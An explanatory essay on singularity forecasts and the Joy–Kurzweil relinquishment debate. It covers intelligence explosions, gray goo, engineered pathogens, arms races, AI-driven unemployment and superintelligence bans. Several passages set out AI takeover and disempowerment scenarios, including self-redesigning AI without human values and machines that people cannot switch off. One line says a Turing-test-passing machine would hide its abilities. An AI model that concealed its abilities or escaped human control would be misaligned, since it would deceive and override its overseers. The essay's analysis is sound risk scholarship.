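# Dangers and social upheaval expected before a technological singularity, and replies to the case for relinquishment

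## What do "technological singularity", "run-up" and "relinquishment" mean?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change so fast that existing models of the future no longer work. The run-up is the years before it, when humans still direct events. Many of the forecasts that futurists who expect a singularity have made for these years are grim, including engineered diseases, machines that copy themselves uncontrollably, arms races, mass unemployment and irreversible dependence on computers. The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, took these forecasts seriously and called for relinquishment, which means deliberately not developing the most dangerous technologies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared most of the forecasts but would give up only a few narrow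 designs. The argument returned in 2025 and 2026 with proposals to ban superintelligence, which is intelligence far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field.

The word "singularity" is borrowed from mathematics, where it marks a point at which a function stops being defined, as 1/x does at x = 0, and from physics, where it marks the centre of a black hole. Its use for human history goes back to John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. In a 1958 tribute, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about ever-accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity", past which human affairs as people know them could not continue. The idea does not require anything to become infinite. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), calls the term a metaphor for people's inability to grasp so radical a shift with their current intelligence.

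### Good's intelligence explosion

Von Neumann was probably thinking of ordinary technical progress. The British statistician I. J. Good added machine intelligence to the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would also be better designers, and the repeated improvement would produce an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

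Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted this condition in *Technological Singularity* but doubted it, arguing that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Kurzweil used the same passage as an epigraph in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, but ended the quotation just before the condition. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

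He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't affect the logic of the argument. The first two steps are nearly true by definition. The argument depends mainly on the third, because nothing in it guarantees that each round of improvement will come as quickly as the last, or come at all once the easy improvements are gone.

### Where the run-up ends

Vinge built his definition on Good's machine but widened it. He thought technology would cause the singularity by creating entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and he listed four ways this could happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large computer networks and their users might do so together. Interfaces might tie people and computers so closely that the users themselves count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the natural human intellect. Whichever came first, old models of the future would fail, and Vinge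 explained why by comparing humans with animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments much faster still would be to us as we are to animals. Without superhuman minds, Vinge thought there would be no singularity, only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

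By Vinge's definition, the run-up ends when someone or something smarter than a human first exists. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. As of late 2026, four years of that period remain.

Kurzweil's 2005 chapter defines the singularity as a "future period" in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance in a technology makes the next one easier, so progress is exponential. He estimates that the rate of fundamental technical innovation doubles every decade. At that pace, the twenty-first century would bring on the order of twenty thousand years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. His account includes smarter-than-human machines, but they arrive well before the singularity. He expects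 computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse by text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person, by 2029. He dates the singularity to around 2045, when he expects people to have merged with their machines and multiplied their intelligence millions of times.

The gap between 2029 and 2045 matters when comparing the two men's predictions. Kurzweil remarks in the 2024 book that a machine able to pass the test would already far exceed the best humans in most fields, and would have to hide this to pass. By Vinge's measure the run-up ends there, but by Kurzweil's it lasts another sixteen years, in which he expects self-improving AI, mature nanotechnology and direct links between brains and computers. A prediction about the 2030s can therefore belong to the run-up for Kurzweil and to the aftermath for Vinge. Asking whether humans still direct events partly avoids this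 problem, but Kurzweil holds that the merged civilization of 2045 will still be human, so he might deny that people ever stop directing events.

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, which fall mainly into three groups: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Kurzweil belongs mostly to the first group and Good to the third, while Vinge's essay draws on more than one.

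### Soft and hard takeoff

A second disagreement is about how long the transition to superintelligence takes once it has begun. In slides for a September talk, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard takeoff, which takes hours to months. People may argue about exactly when a soft takeoff started and finished. Vinge thought a hard takeoff would take perhaps less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. He imagined it as a side effect of some innocent experiment or as the chaotic climax of a military arms race.

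The speed depends on the weak point in Good's argument, and a simple equation that Sandberg discusses makes the dependence plain. Let X stand for the stock of knowledge and suppose that it grows at the rate

X′(t) = g · X(t)^φ

where g is a positive constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds the making of new knowledge. If φ is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If φ is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Should the first take ten years, the next takes five and the one after that two and a half, and the whole endless series is over within twenty years. If φ is one half, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as its predecessor, and growth gets steadily less explosive. Good's third step goes through easily with φ at 1 or above, but the argument itself supplies no number.

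Some growth economists rule out values above 1 because knowledge cannot become infinite in a finite time. Sandberg thinks this is too quick, because a model may describe the world well for a while and then break down near the critical date. The breakdown would itself mark an abrupt change of regime. Vinge suggested, half in jest, a more pessimistic law under which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Exponential growth in hardware power would then produce only linear improvement in software, and there might be no singularity.

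Only a soft takeoff leaves a long run-up to describe, at least where AI causes the upheaval. If machines surpass human ability slowly, their effects on work, weapons and government build up over years, giving people time to see them and respond. A hard takeoff begins as suddenly as an avalanche or an earthquake, and the years before it may look much like any others. This helps explain why the forecasters with the most to say about the coming decades, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, are the ones Vinge listed under soft takeoff.

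However, the link is weaker than it looks. In 1993 Vinge expected visible symptoms, such as the automation of ever higher-level jobs, but he also thought the singularity's arrival might surprise even the researchers who caused it. An arms race that ended in a hard takeoff would make the period before it turbulent. An engineered plague could occur in any decade, regardless of progress in AI.

### GNR, and four ways of holding back

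Joy began with that last kind of danger. He grouped three technologies under the initials GNR: genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, which in this debate includes AI. All three involve self-replication, so one organism or tiny robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy added that GNR weapons would need neither the rare materials nor the large facilities of twentieth-century weapons programmes, so small groups could do mass harm with knowledge alone, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Kurzweil adopted the grouping and, in his reply, listed the dangers in the order he expected them: pathogens made in college laboratories, then self-replicating nanomachines at least one decade and probably more than two after 2000, then robots more intelligent than people.

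Joy proposed limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. For Kurzweil, the central question was how much to give up, and he distinguished several levels. The most extreme was the position of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who would have renounced all modern technology. Broad relinquishment gives up a whole field, and Kurzweil's example was nanotechnology. Fine-grained relinquishment gives up only specific dangerous designs or publications while the field continues. As an example, he cited a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, an organisation founded by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, that nanotechnologists should not build physical entities able to replicate themselves in a natural environment.

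Kurzweil and the philosopher Max More of the Extropy Institute both took Joy to be calling for broad relinquishment. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), More understood him to mean all three GNR fields and everything associated with them. Joy's text is more ambiguous than either man's reading of it. In discussing enforcement, he writes of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies", and the precedent he most admires is the American decision to abandon biological weapons. That decision gave up one use of biology but not the science itself, which makes it fine-grained relinquishment on Kurzweil's scale.

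Regulation and moratoriums are often called relinquishment too. Regulation lets a technology go ahead on conditions that an authority sets and checks. For example, Joy mentions that by 2000 the US Department of Agriculture had approved about 50 genetically engineered crops for unlimited release. A moratorium is an agreed halt, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. A draft bill of March 2026 from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop the construction of new data centres until legislation that protects the public from the dangers of AI is in force. Unlike relinquishment, a moratorium includes terms for ending it, but if nobody can meet those terms, the halt is permanent in practice.

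Real proposals mix these policies. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill from September 2026, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence (relinquishment), a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has written its rules (moratorium), and a system of model reviews after that (regulation). Whether the ban is broad or fine-grained depends on how superintelligence is defined, and the bill sets a low threshold. It counts any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This threshold is human parity, which Kurzweil expects by 2029, and it is well below an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds.

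Supporters of such bans tend to see them as narrow. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, would "close the Gates" to superintelligence and to uncontrollable artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities), but would build many other forms of AI. A developer whose whole aim is general ability could fairly call the same ban broad.

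### Chronology

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described the promise of molecular machines and the danger of runaway replicators. Vinge presented his singularity paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Joy's essay appeared in *Wired* in April 2000. More answered it on 7 May, and Kurzweil's *Promise and Peril* followed on 23 October. Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and *The Singularity is Nearer* in 2024. In 2025 Aguirre published his case for closing the gates, and that October the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. On 3 September 2026 Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician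 to seek an outright ban. Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September, and Joey Cappelletti of the Associated Press wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

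## What physical dangers do futurists expect before a singularity?

Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons, mainly because they involve self-replication and small groups could get access to them. With self-replication, the amount of harm no longer depends on the attacker's effort, since a person who releases a contagious organism does the same work whether it infects a hundred people or a hundred million. Self-replication also makes accidents worse, because a mistake can keep growing after the people who made it have noticed. Joy knew the problem from his work on computer networks, but there the worst that runaway copying could do was disable a machine or network.

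Access by small groups increases the number of people who could do the harm. Joy put no numbers on this, but a simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose that each person able to build such a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any given year, independently of the others. If a thousand people have the ability, the chance that at least one of them uses it is about 0.1% a year. If a million people have it, the chance is

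1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63% a year. This is what Joy's "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" adds to the older fear of weapons of mass destruction, which only a few people had the means to build.

Joy overstates the contrast with older weapons. Smallpox replicates too, and Joy counts biological weapons among the technologies of the twentieth century. He claims only that they tended to require large-scale work, a barrier he expected genetic engineering to remove. How far it does so depends on how much of the work is written knowledge, which anybody can copy, and how much is laboratory skill. AI fits the pattern least well, because training the most capable systems takes enormous data centres, which is why the moratorium bill from Sanders's office can target buildings. However, a small group that obtains a copy of a trained model can run it for far less than it cost to make.

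### Kurzweil's sequence of dangers

In his 2000 reply, Kurzweil summarised Joy's view as a sequence of dangers from pathogens to replicators to robots. He adopted this sequence as his own in a July 2005 lecture, published as *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2006). He added that each technology will help to overcome the previous danger but will bring a greater one of its own. For example, nanomachines in the bloodstream could destroy pathogens, but nanomachines could also run wild. AI could manage the defences against them, but the AI would then be a concern itself.

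Joy's narrow concern about genetic engineering was that it could lead to what he called a White Plague, after a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, maddened by the murder of his family, releases a disease that kills selectively. Joy thought a military programme, an accident or a terrorist could produce something similar. Kurzweil agreed, and wrote in 2000 that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb.

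This danger is the easiest to imagine because natural plagues have already shown what a replicating agent can do. Mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism built from mirror images of natural molecules, is harder to imagine. It is uncertain how easily people could make a dangerous replicating agent on purpose. In his lecture, Kurzweil cites trends rather than answering this directly. The cost of reading one base pair of DNA fell from $10 in 1990 to 2 cents in 2004, and scientists sequenced the SARS virus in 31 days, compared with 15 years for HIV. But reading a genome is a different task from making a dangerous organism, and fast sequencing helps people fight an outbreak at least as much as it helps anyone start one.

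Kurzweil considered nanotechnology safer than biotechnology in one respect, because engineers could build machines that must fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server, whereas a living cell carries its own. But he also considered it more dangerous, because nanomachines could be physically stronger and more intelligent than anything made of protein.

For the third danger, Joy relied heavily on Moravec, who argued that biological species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. When the isthmus of Panama joined the Americas, placental mammals from the north took only a few thousand years to eliminate almost all the marsupials of the south. Moravec thought robots in a completely free market would do the same to people, even without malice. Robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford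 to live. He added that governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output.

Kurzweil's version is closer to the present debate. He worried about an AI that can rapidly and repeatedly redesign itself and that does not share human values, such as keeping human civilization going. In the lecture, he called this the most daunting of the three challenges.

One weakness in the claim that each technology will supply a defence against the last is timing. Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to arrive well after the first engineered pathogens, so if people are counting on it for protection from engineered diseases, they will have to rely on biological defences in the meantime. Kurzweil addressed this problem in his lecture, pointing to new technologies with a broad-spectrum effect that he thought were close at hand.

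The sequence is also weak at its end, because no later technology follows AI. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard quotes Kurzweil's admission that against hostile AI "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable". Hibbard concluded that AI needs collectively agreed regulation, as nuclear weapons and viruses do. He also pointed out that Kurzweil and Joy had argued together in October 2005 against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, so Kurzweil did accept secrecy for some dangerous knowledge.

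In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) wrote that an AI general enough to stop a nuclear attack could also be used for offence. He expected that people would be unable to fully understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, even with an explanation, and he called better human governance the most important way to keep AI safe. That answer is sensible, but it no longer relies on the next invention to rescue people from the last one.

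### Drexler's arithmetic

Gray goo, the second danger in the sequence, is the one people have worked out in most detail. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined an assembler, a machine smaller than a living cell that builds things, including copies of itself, from atoms or small groups of atoms. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints the calculation that made the idea famous. Drexler allowed his replicator a billion atoms, which he thought generous, and assumed it could place a million each second. It would then copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions.

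Ten hours contain 36 of these periods. If only the first machine did any building, it would make 36 copies. If every copy also builds copies, the population doubles each time, and after ten hours it is

2^36 = 68,719,476,736

or about 69 billion. At this point the danger would still be almost invisible. If the average atom weighs about as much as carbon, 69 billion of these machines weigh little more than a milligram. They reach a ton after about 65 doublings, or 18 hours, which matches Drexler's remark that they would do so in less than a day. By hour 29, after some 106 doublings, they would outweigh all the carbon in all living things. Nearly all the damage happens in the last few doublings, so anyone who waits for visible harm has hardly any time left.

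Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, at least if people had not prepared. Joy had enjoyed Drexler's book in the 1980s. He reread it in 1999, after a physicist told him that molecular electronics had become practical, and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. He now thought the disaster could begin with "a simple laboratory accident".

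### What limits gray goo

The doubling arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that a real machine could keep doubling. Freitas and Merkle point out that a replicator is likely to wear out or suffer damage after some number of copies. The fullest study of the limits is Freitas (2000), *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, which appeared within weeks of Joy's essay and was partly a response to it. "Global ecophagy", the eating of the whole living environment, is Freitas's name for gray goo.

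Freitas estimated that the simplest machine able to digest living matter would need about 70 million atoms, far fewer than Drexler's billion, and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. If nothing else limited their spread, its descendants could convert the biosphere into more such machines in about 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours.

Distance would slow the machines. Drifting at the average speed of the wind, about 10 metres per second, they would need roughly a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point. An attacker could cut that to 40 minutes by releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites. Distance therefore protects much better against an accident, which starts in one laboratory, than against a planned attack. Shortages of certain elements would also slow the machines. The designs of the time used far more sulphur than living things contain, which could have made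 copying up to 41 times slower, though better designs might need less.

Heat is the more serious obstacle. Breaking and remaking chemical bonds gives off energy, and Freitas assumed that the machines would release about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of themselves that they built. The Earth can lose heat to space only by radiating it, at a rate that depends on its temperature. If the machines' last doubling releases an amount of energy E, the shortest time it can take without pushing the surface above a temperature T is

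t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

where R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant from the physics of radiation, and S is the power that arrives from the Sun. The faster the machines work, the hotter the planet has to become. Freitas left out the greenhouse effect, so his Earth starts at only 8°C. Converted from his seconds, the results are as follows.

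| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C | about 19 months | about 14 hours |
| 27°C | about 4 months | about 3 hours |
| 100°C | about 12 days | about 17 minutes |

Freitas's best-known figure comes from the first row. Replicators that add only about 4°C to global temperatures, which he thought was near the threshold for immediate detection by climate scientists, would need around 20 months to finish consuming the biosphere. Faster ones would be detected sooner as hot spots. The heat limit also slows replication early. In his example with a ceiling of 27°C, free exponential growth ends when the machines reach 0.001% of the mass of living things, and the last 17 or so doublings take about seven months instead of half an hour. Very slow replicators might avoid the heat problem, but they would have to outpace regrowth, which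 Freitas thought could replace between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year.

The protection that heat provides depends on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler had suggested that nearly reversible chemistry might in theory reduce this to 0.1 megajoules, and the right-hand column of the table shows how little protection would remain. Freitas replied that no known design comes close. Living things, after billions of years of evolution, still take in about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. Freitas may well be right about early machines, but his reply is an engineering judgement, not a law of physics.

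In Freitas's most worrying case, airborne machines, or "gray dust", take carbon from the air rather than from living things, draw power from sunlight, and multiply until they block out the Sun. If they copied themselves every 2,750 seconds, they would dim sunlight by 1% after 1.85 days, which is about the smallest dimming that instruments of the time could detect. About 3.5 hours later there would be a hundred times as many, and the sky would be dark. Growth would then slow sharply because the machines would shade one another. Sensitive dust monitors might detect them much earlier. Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined allows early detection, but this is true only if somebody has built the monitors and defences in advance. He and Merkle later wrote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that effective countermeasures are feasible but need significant effort.

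Freitas, one of nanotechnology's strongest supporters, flatly disagreed with Joy about the likelihood of an accident. He thought a machine that could digest every kind of living matter would be extremely hard to design and highly unlikely to arise without long, deliberate work. Yet he also called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial life in non-biological hardware, meaning machines that forage and replicate on their own, though he exempted software simulations. In Kurzweil's terms, this is fine-grained relinquishment.

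Drexler eventually went further than Freitas on accidents. He and Chris Phoenix argued in the 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that manufacturing with molecular precision needs no free-living replicators. Systems that cannot copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody has a commercial reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, described the alternative as a desktop factory with "no more mobility than a desktop printer". He called gray goo an obsolete distraction and regretted giving it such a catchy name, but wrote that physical law does not forbid runaway replication.

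Kurzweil accepted that manufacturing would not need replicators, but he was not reassured. In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* he argued that armies might still want them, that terrorists could defeat the safeguards, and that any defence against hostile replicators would eventually have to replicate as well. Phoenix and Drexler's argument is strong against Joy's laboratory accident, because routine manufacturing would no longer involve replicators that might escape. It has much less force against somebody who wants a weapon, and Drexler himself said that the chief danger lay in what people would choose to do with the technology.

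### Arms races

Joy called an arms race over GNR "perhaps the greatest risk", because one is very hard to end once it has begun. His example was the Manhattan Project, whose physicists began work for fear that Hitler would get the atomic bomb first but did not stop when Germany surrendered. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led them, argued for continuing so that the new United Nations would know about atomic weapons when it began. Joy found this reason strange and suspected that momentum mattered more, since the first test was close.

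They also went ahead despite a possible danger to the whole world. An early calculation by Edward Teller had suggested that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to Joy, a revised calculation reduced the chance to three in a million, though Teller said he later ruled it out entirely. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry.

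Joy thought a race over GNR would be worse. Governments built the weapons of the twentieth century largely in their own laboratories, while companies develop GNR for profit and have no reason to advertise the dangers. The people racing face no enemy whose defeat would give them a reason to stop. The weapons might also be more tempting to use. Joy suggested that a nanotechnological device could attack only one region, or only people with certain genes, so the attacker need not be suicidal.

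By 2024 Kurzweil was making a similar argument about AI. Superintelligence could bring enormous wealth and a decisive advantage in war, so military powers have strong incentives to race for it, and a country that is rushing may neglect the precautions that keep its own systems under control. He gave autonomous weapons as an example of how hard restraint is. As of 2024, every major military power except China had declined to endorse the campaign to ban them, and China later said it favoured banning their use but not their development. Unlike pathogens or replicators, an arms race does no physical damage by itself, but it makes the other dangers more likely because it gives people a reason to build things they would otherwise leave alone, and to build them too quickly.

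Kurzweil took comfort from the fact that nuclear war has not happened, although most people around him thought it almost inevitable when he was growing up. However, only a few governments have ever had to refrain from starting one. If Joy is right about access by small groups, thousands or millions of people would have to show the same restraint, including some who have nothing to lose.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

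Joy quotes two estimates of the overall danger. The philosopher John Leslie concluded in 1996 that the risk of human extinction is at least 30%. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. The two estimates are compatible, although Joy presents them as if one were gloomy and the other hopeful. Kurzweil's estimate implies a risk below 50%, so a person who put the risk at 40% could agree with both men.

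The two estimates also measure different things. Leslie's is the chance of human extinction from any cause, while Kurzweil's is the chance of getting through a particular period of history, and he does not define what failure would mean. Joy gives no time limit for either, which makes them hard to use. A 30% risk spread evenly over one century is about 0.36% a year, but over five centuries it is only about 0.07%. As Joy observed, neither estimate counts the many terrible outcomes that fall short of extinction. Leslie's figure would exclude, for example, an engineered disease that killed a billion people.

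Leslie thought that anyone who accepts the physicist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument should estimate the risk as substantially higher. The argument starts from the premise that people should hesitate to believe they are exceptionally early among all the humans who will ever live. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far, and that the total will be either 200 billion or 20 trillion. A person picked at random from the shorter history has a one-in-two chance of being among the first 100 billion, compared with one in 200 for the longer history. Someone who initially gave the shorter history a 30% chance should therefore multiply its odds by 100, which raises its probability to about 98%.

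The size of that jump is a good reason for suspicion. It depends entirely on treating one's own place in history as a random draw, and uses no facts about pathogens, nanomachines or AI. Leslie said that the argument can't be used to estimate risk on its own, only to revise estimates that people reach by looking at actual dangers. Those estimates are still matters of judgement. Freitas calculated how fast gray goo could spread but not how likely anyone is to build it, and Kurzweil recommends being "cautiously optimistic" in his 2024 essay without giving a number.

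## What social changes do they expect before a singularity?

The social changes that futurists expect would follow from ordinary decisions about whom to hire, what to buy and whose advice to take, whereas gray goo and engineered plagues would require somebody to build a weapon or make a terrible mistake. In 1993 Vinge described a few of these changes as "symptoms" that people should see as the singularity approaches.

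The main symptom Vinge expected was machines taking over higher and higher-level jobs. By 1993, he wrote, programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design had already released people from most low-level drudgery, leaving truly productive work to a "steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". He expected this to end in true technological unemployment, in which machines eliminate jobs and new kinds of work do not replace them. Vinge wrote that the many earlier predictions of such unemployment would "finally come true", implying that they had been wrong until then.

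Another symptom Vinge expected was that ideas would spread ever faster, so that even the most radical would quickly become commonplace. He thought science-fiction writers had felt this first. They had once set their wildest inventions millions of years in the future, but now found that careful extrapolation led to the unknowable within decades. He expected other creative people to face the same problem, and had heard comic-book writers worry about how to make anything look spectacular once technology had made it ordinary.

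Vinge also described what people would see if no singularity were coming. Improvements in computer hardware would slow in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work they required. This is the easiest part of his forecast to check because it has a date, while his symptoms of an approaching singularity have no dates or amounts.

### Why work might not come back

Vinge did not explain why automation should cause lasting unemployment this time. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and read Joy's essay when it first appeared, gives a much fuller explanation in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He expects AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, perhaps within one or two years.

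He begins with how automation has usually gone. Suppose that machines take over a share a of the work in some job, at negligible cost. The worker can then spend the whole day on what remains, and produces

1 / (1 − a)

times as much as before. With a at 0.9 that is ten times as much, and at 0.99 it is a hundred times. Workers therefore become more productive as long as the machines leave them something to do. When a reaches 1 they add nothing, and have to find other jobs. American farming went through all of this. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and now only a few percent do, but the others found work in factories and later in offices.

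Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" a repeat. AI is progressing faster than earlier technologies did, and people are slow to retrain. AI also covers a much wider range of abilities. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general skills, so graduates who could not get into one field used to be able to try another, but AI is entering all of them at once. It will probably be good at the new jobs too. The gaps that machines leave, which keep *a* below 1, may also close quickly, because AI companies look for weaknesses in each model and train the next one to remove them. Amodei also sees AI advancing from the lowest levels of human ability to the highest, so the people it displaces first may be those who find it hardest to change jobs. He fears that they could form an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

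In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, so no one can refute him with employment figures from 2026. He agrees that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet when he wrote.

Amodei considers several objections, including that companies may adopt AI slowly, people may move into physical work, and some jobs may need a human touch. He thinks the first two would mostly delay the problem, and doubts that the third can provide work for nearly everyone. Another objection is that people would always have something to sell because of the law of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The more able party does best to concentrate on the work where its lead is greatest and buy the rest.

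However, the law does not guarantee a living wage. If an AI can write a report for ten cents, no employer will pay a person more than ten cents for an equally good one. Amodei adds that if AIs are thousands of times as productive as people, even a tiny transaction cost could make trading with people not worthwhile. Comparative advantage protects wages better while computing power is scarce, because every hour an AI spends on reports is then an hour it can't spend on more valuable work. So the strength of this objection depends on how fast the supply of computing power grows.

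Kurzweil is more hopeful. According to a review from the Cato Institute, his 2024 book cites a 2023 McKinsey report, which found that existing technology could automate tasks that take up 63% of working time in developed economies. He thinks companies could automate half of that by 2030 if they adopt AI quickly, whereas McKinsey expected it to take until 2045. Many workers would lose their jobs and be unable to retrain in time. But Kurzweil expects AI to create new kinds of work, and enough wealth to pay for a stronger safety net for those who cannot retrain. He accepts that income support does not replace the sense of purpose people get from a job.

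Kurzweil and Amodei agree that many jobs will disappear quickly, but they disagree about whether machines will also do the new jobs. Kurzweil's view that they won't seems at odds with his prediction that machines will match people by 2029. It makes more sense alongside his belief that people will connect their brains to computers, because enhanced workers might keep up. Anyone who loses a job before that technology is ready would still need the safety net.

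Rising wages in the next few years would not show that Kurzweil is right. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple model, inspired by simulations from the economists Korinek and Suh, in which machines take over a growing share of tasks until they do all of them. Wages rise for a while, then collapse before automation is complete. This fits the farming example, in which workers get more valuable until shortly before nobody needs them.

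### Priced out of land and energy

In the passage that Joy quotes, Moravec expects robot industries to bid up the price of some necessities, so people who lost their wages could not count on everything they need becoming cheap. For example, if a family can pay $1,000 a year for the field that feeds it, but a robot company can earn $50,000 a year by covering the field with solar panels, the owner will rent it to the company. The same could happen to all the land and energy that people use.

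Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar outcome, which they call absolute disempowerment. People struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich, partly because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and partly because markets stop maintaining the supply chains that only humans use. Because thinking would be cheap, entertainment might remain abundant even if food and housing became scarce.

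All this applies to people who have only their labour to sell. In the example, the owner of the field gets up to fifty times as much rent as before. Moravec's comparison with the South American marsupials fails here because people, unlike marsupials, can own land and pass laws.

Joy quotes Moravec's view that humanity's main job in this century will be "ensuring continued cooperation from the robot industries" by passing laws that require them to be "nice". In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec expected four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade, starting with reptile-scale machines from 2000 to 2010. He expected robots to be fully superior to humans about fifty years after he wrote, at which point people could stop working. The Futurist (1999) summarised his forecast as a long retirement, beginning as early as 2050, in which robots provide unprecedented wealth and health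 but people may end up like pets or animals in a nature preserve.

Taxes on the robots would pay for this retirement. In Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec said that a robot company settling in a country would have to pay taxes to the local population. His models were Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, where he said almost everybody is rich. That is true mainly of citizens. Most people living in both countries are foreign workers with no claim to the citizens' share of the oil money, so the example also shows how a rich state can leave out most of its residents. Moravec saw that the plan needed "a little bit of human collusion", with international rules to protect countries that could not manage alone. Without such rules, a company could settle wherever taxes were lowest.

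### Dependence, or rule by a few

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil reprinted a bleak passage about intelligent machines and revealed only on the next page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. Joy found the passage more troubling than anything else in the book and reprinted it in his own essay. Both Kurzweil and Joy condemn Kaczynski's crimes. One of the bombs gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. But he saw some merit in the argument and felt compelled to confront it.

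Kaczynski starts by assuming that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people, so no human work is necessary. People then either let the machines make all their own decisions or keep control of them.

Kaczynski expects that if people let machines make the decisions, they will drift into dependence on them, without deliberately surrendering power or facing a revolt by the machines. People will hand over one decision after another because the machines get better results. As society becomes more complex, the decisions that keep it running will become too difficult for any human to make. By then nobody will be able to turn the machines off, because people will depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

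If people keep control, an average person may still control a car or a personal computer, but a tiny elite will control the large systems. Kaczynski thought this was already the case, but he expected better techniques to give the elite more power over the masses, whose work it would no longer need. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else. A more humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out. A kind-hearted elite might instead provide for everyone's physical needs, give each person a wholesome hobby and "treat" anyone who became dissatisfied. Kaczynski thought people in such a society might be happy, but would have the status of domestic animals.

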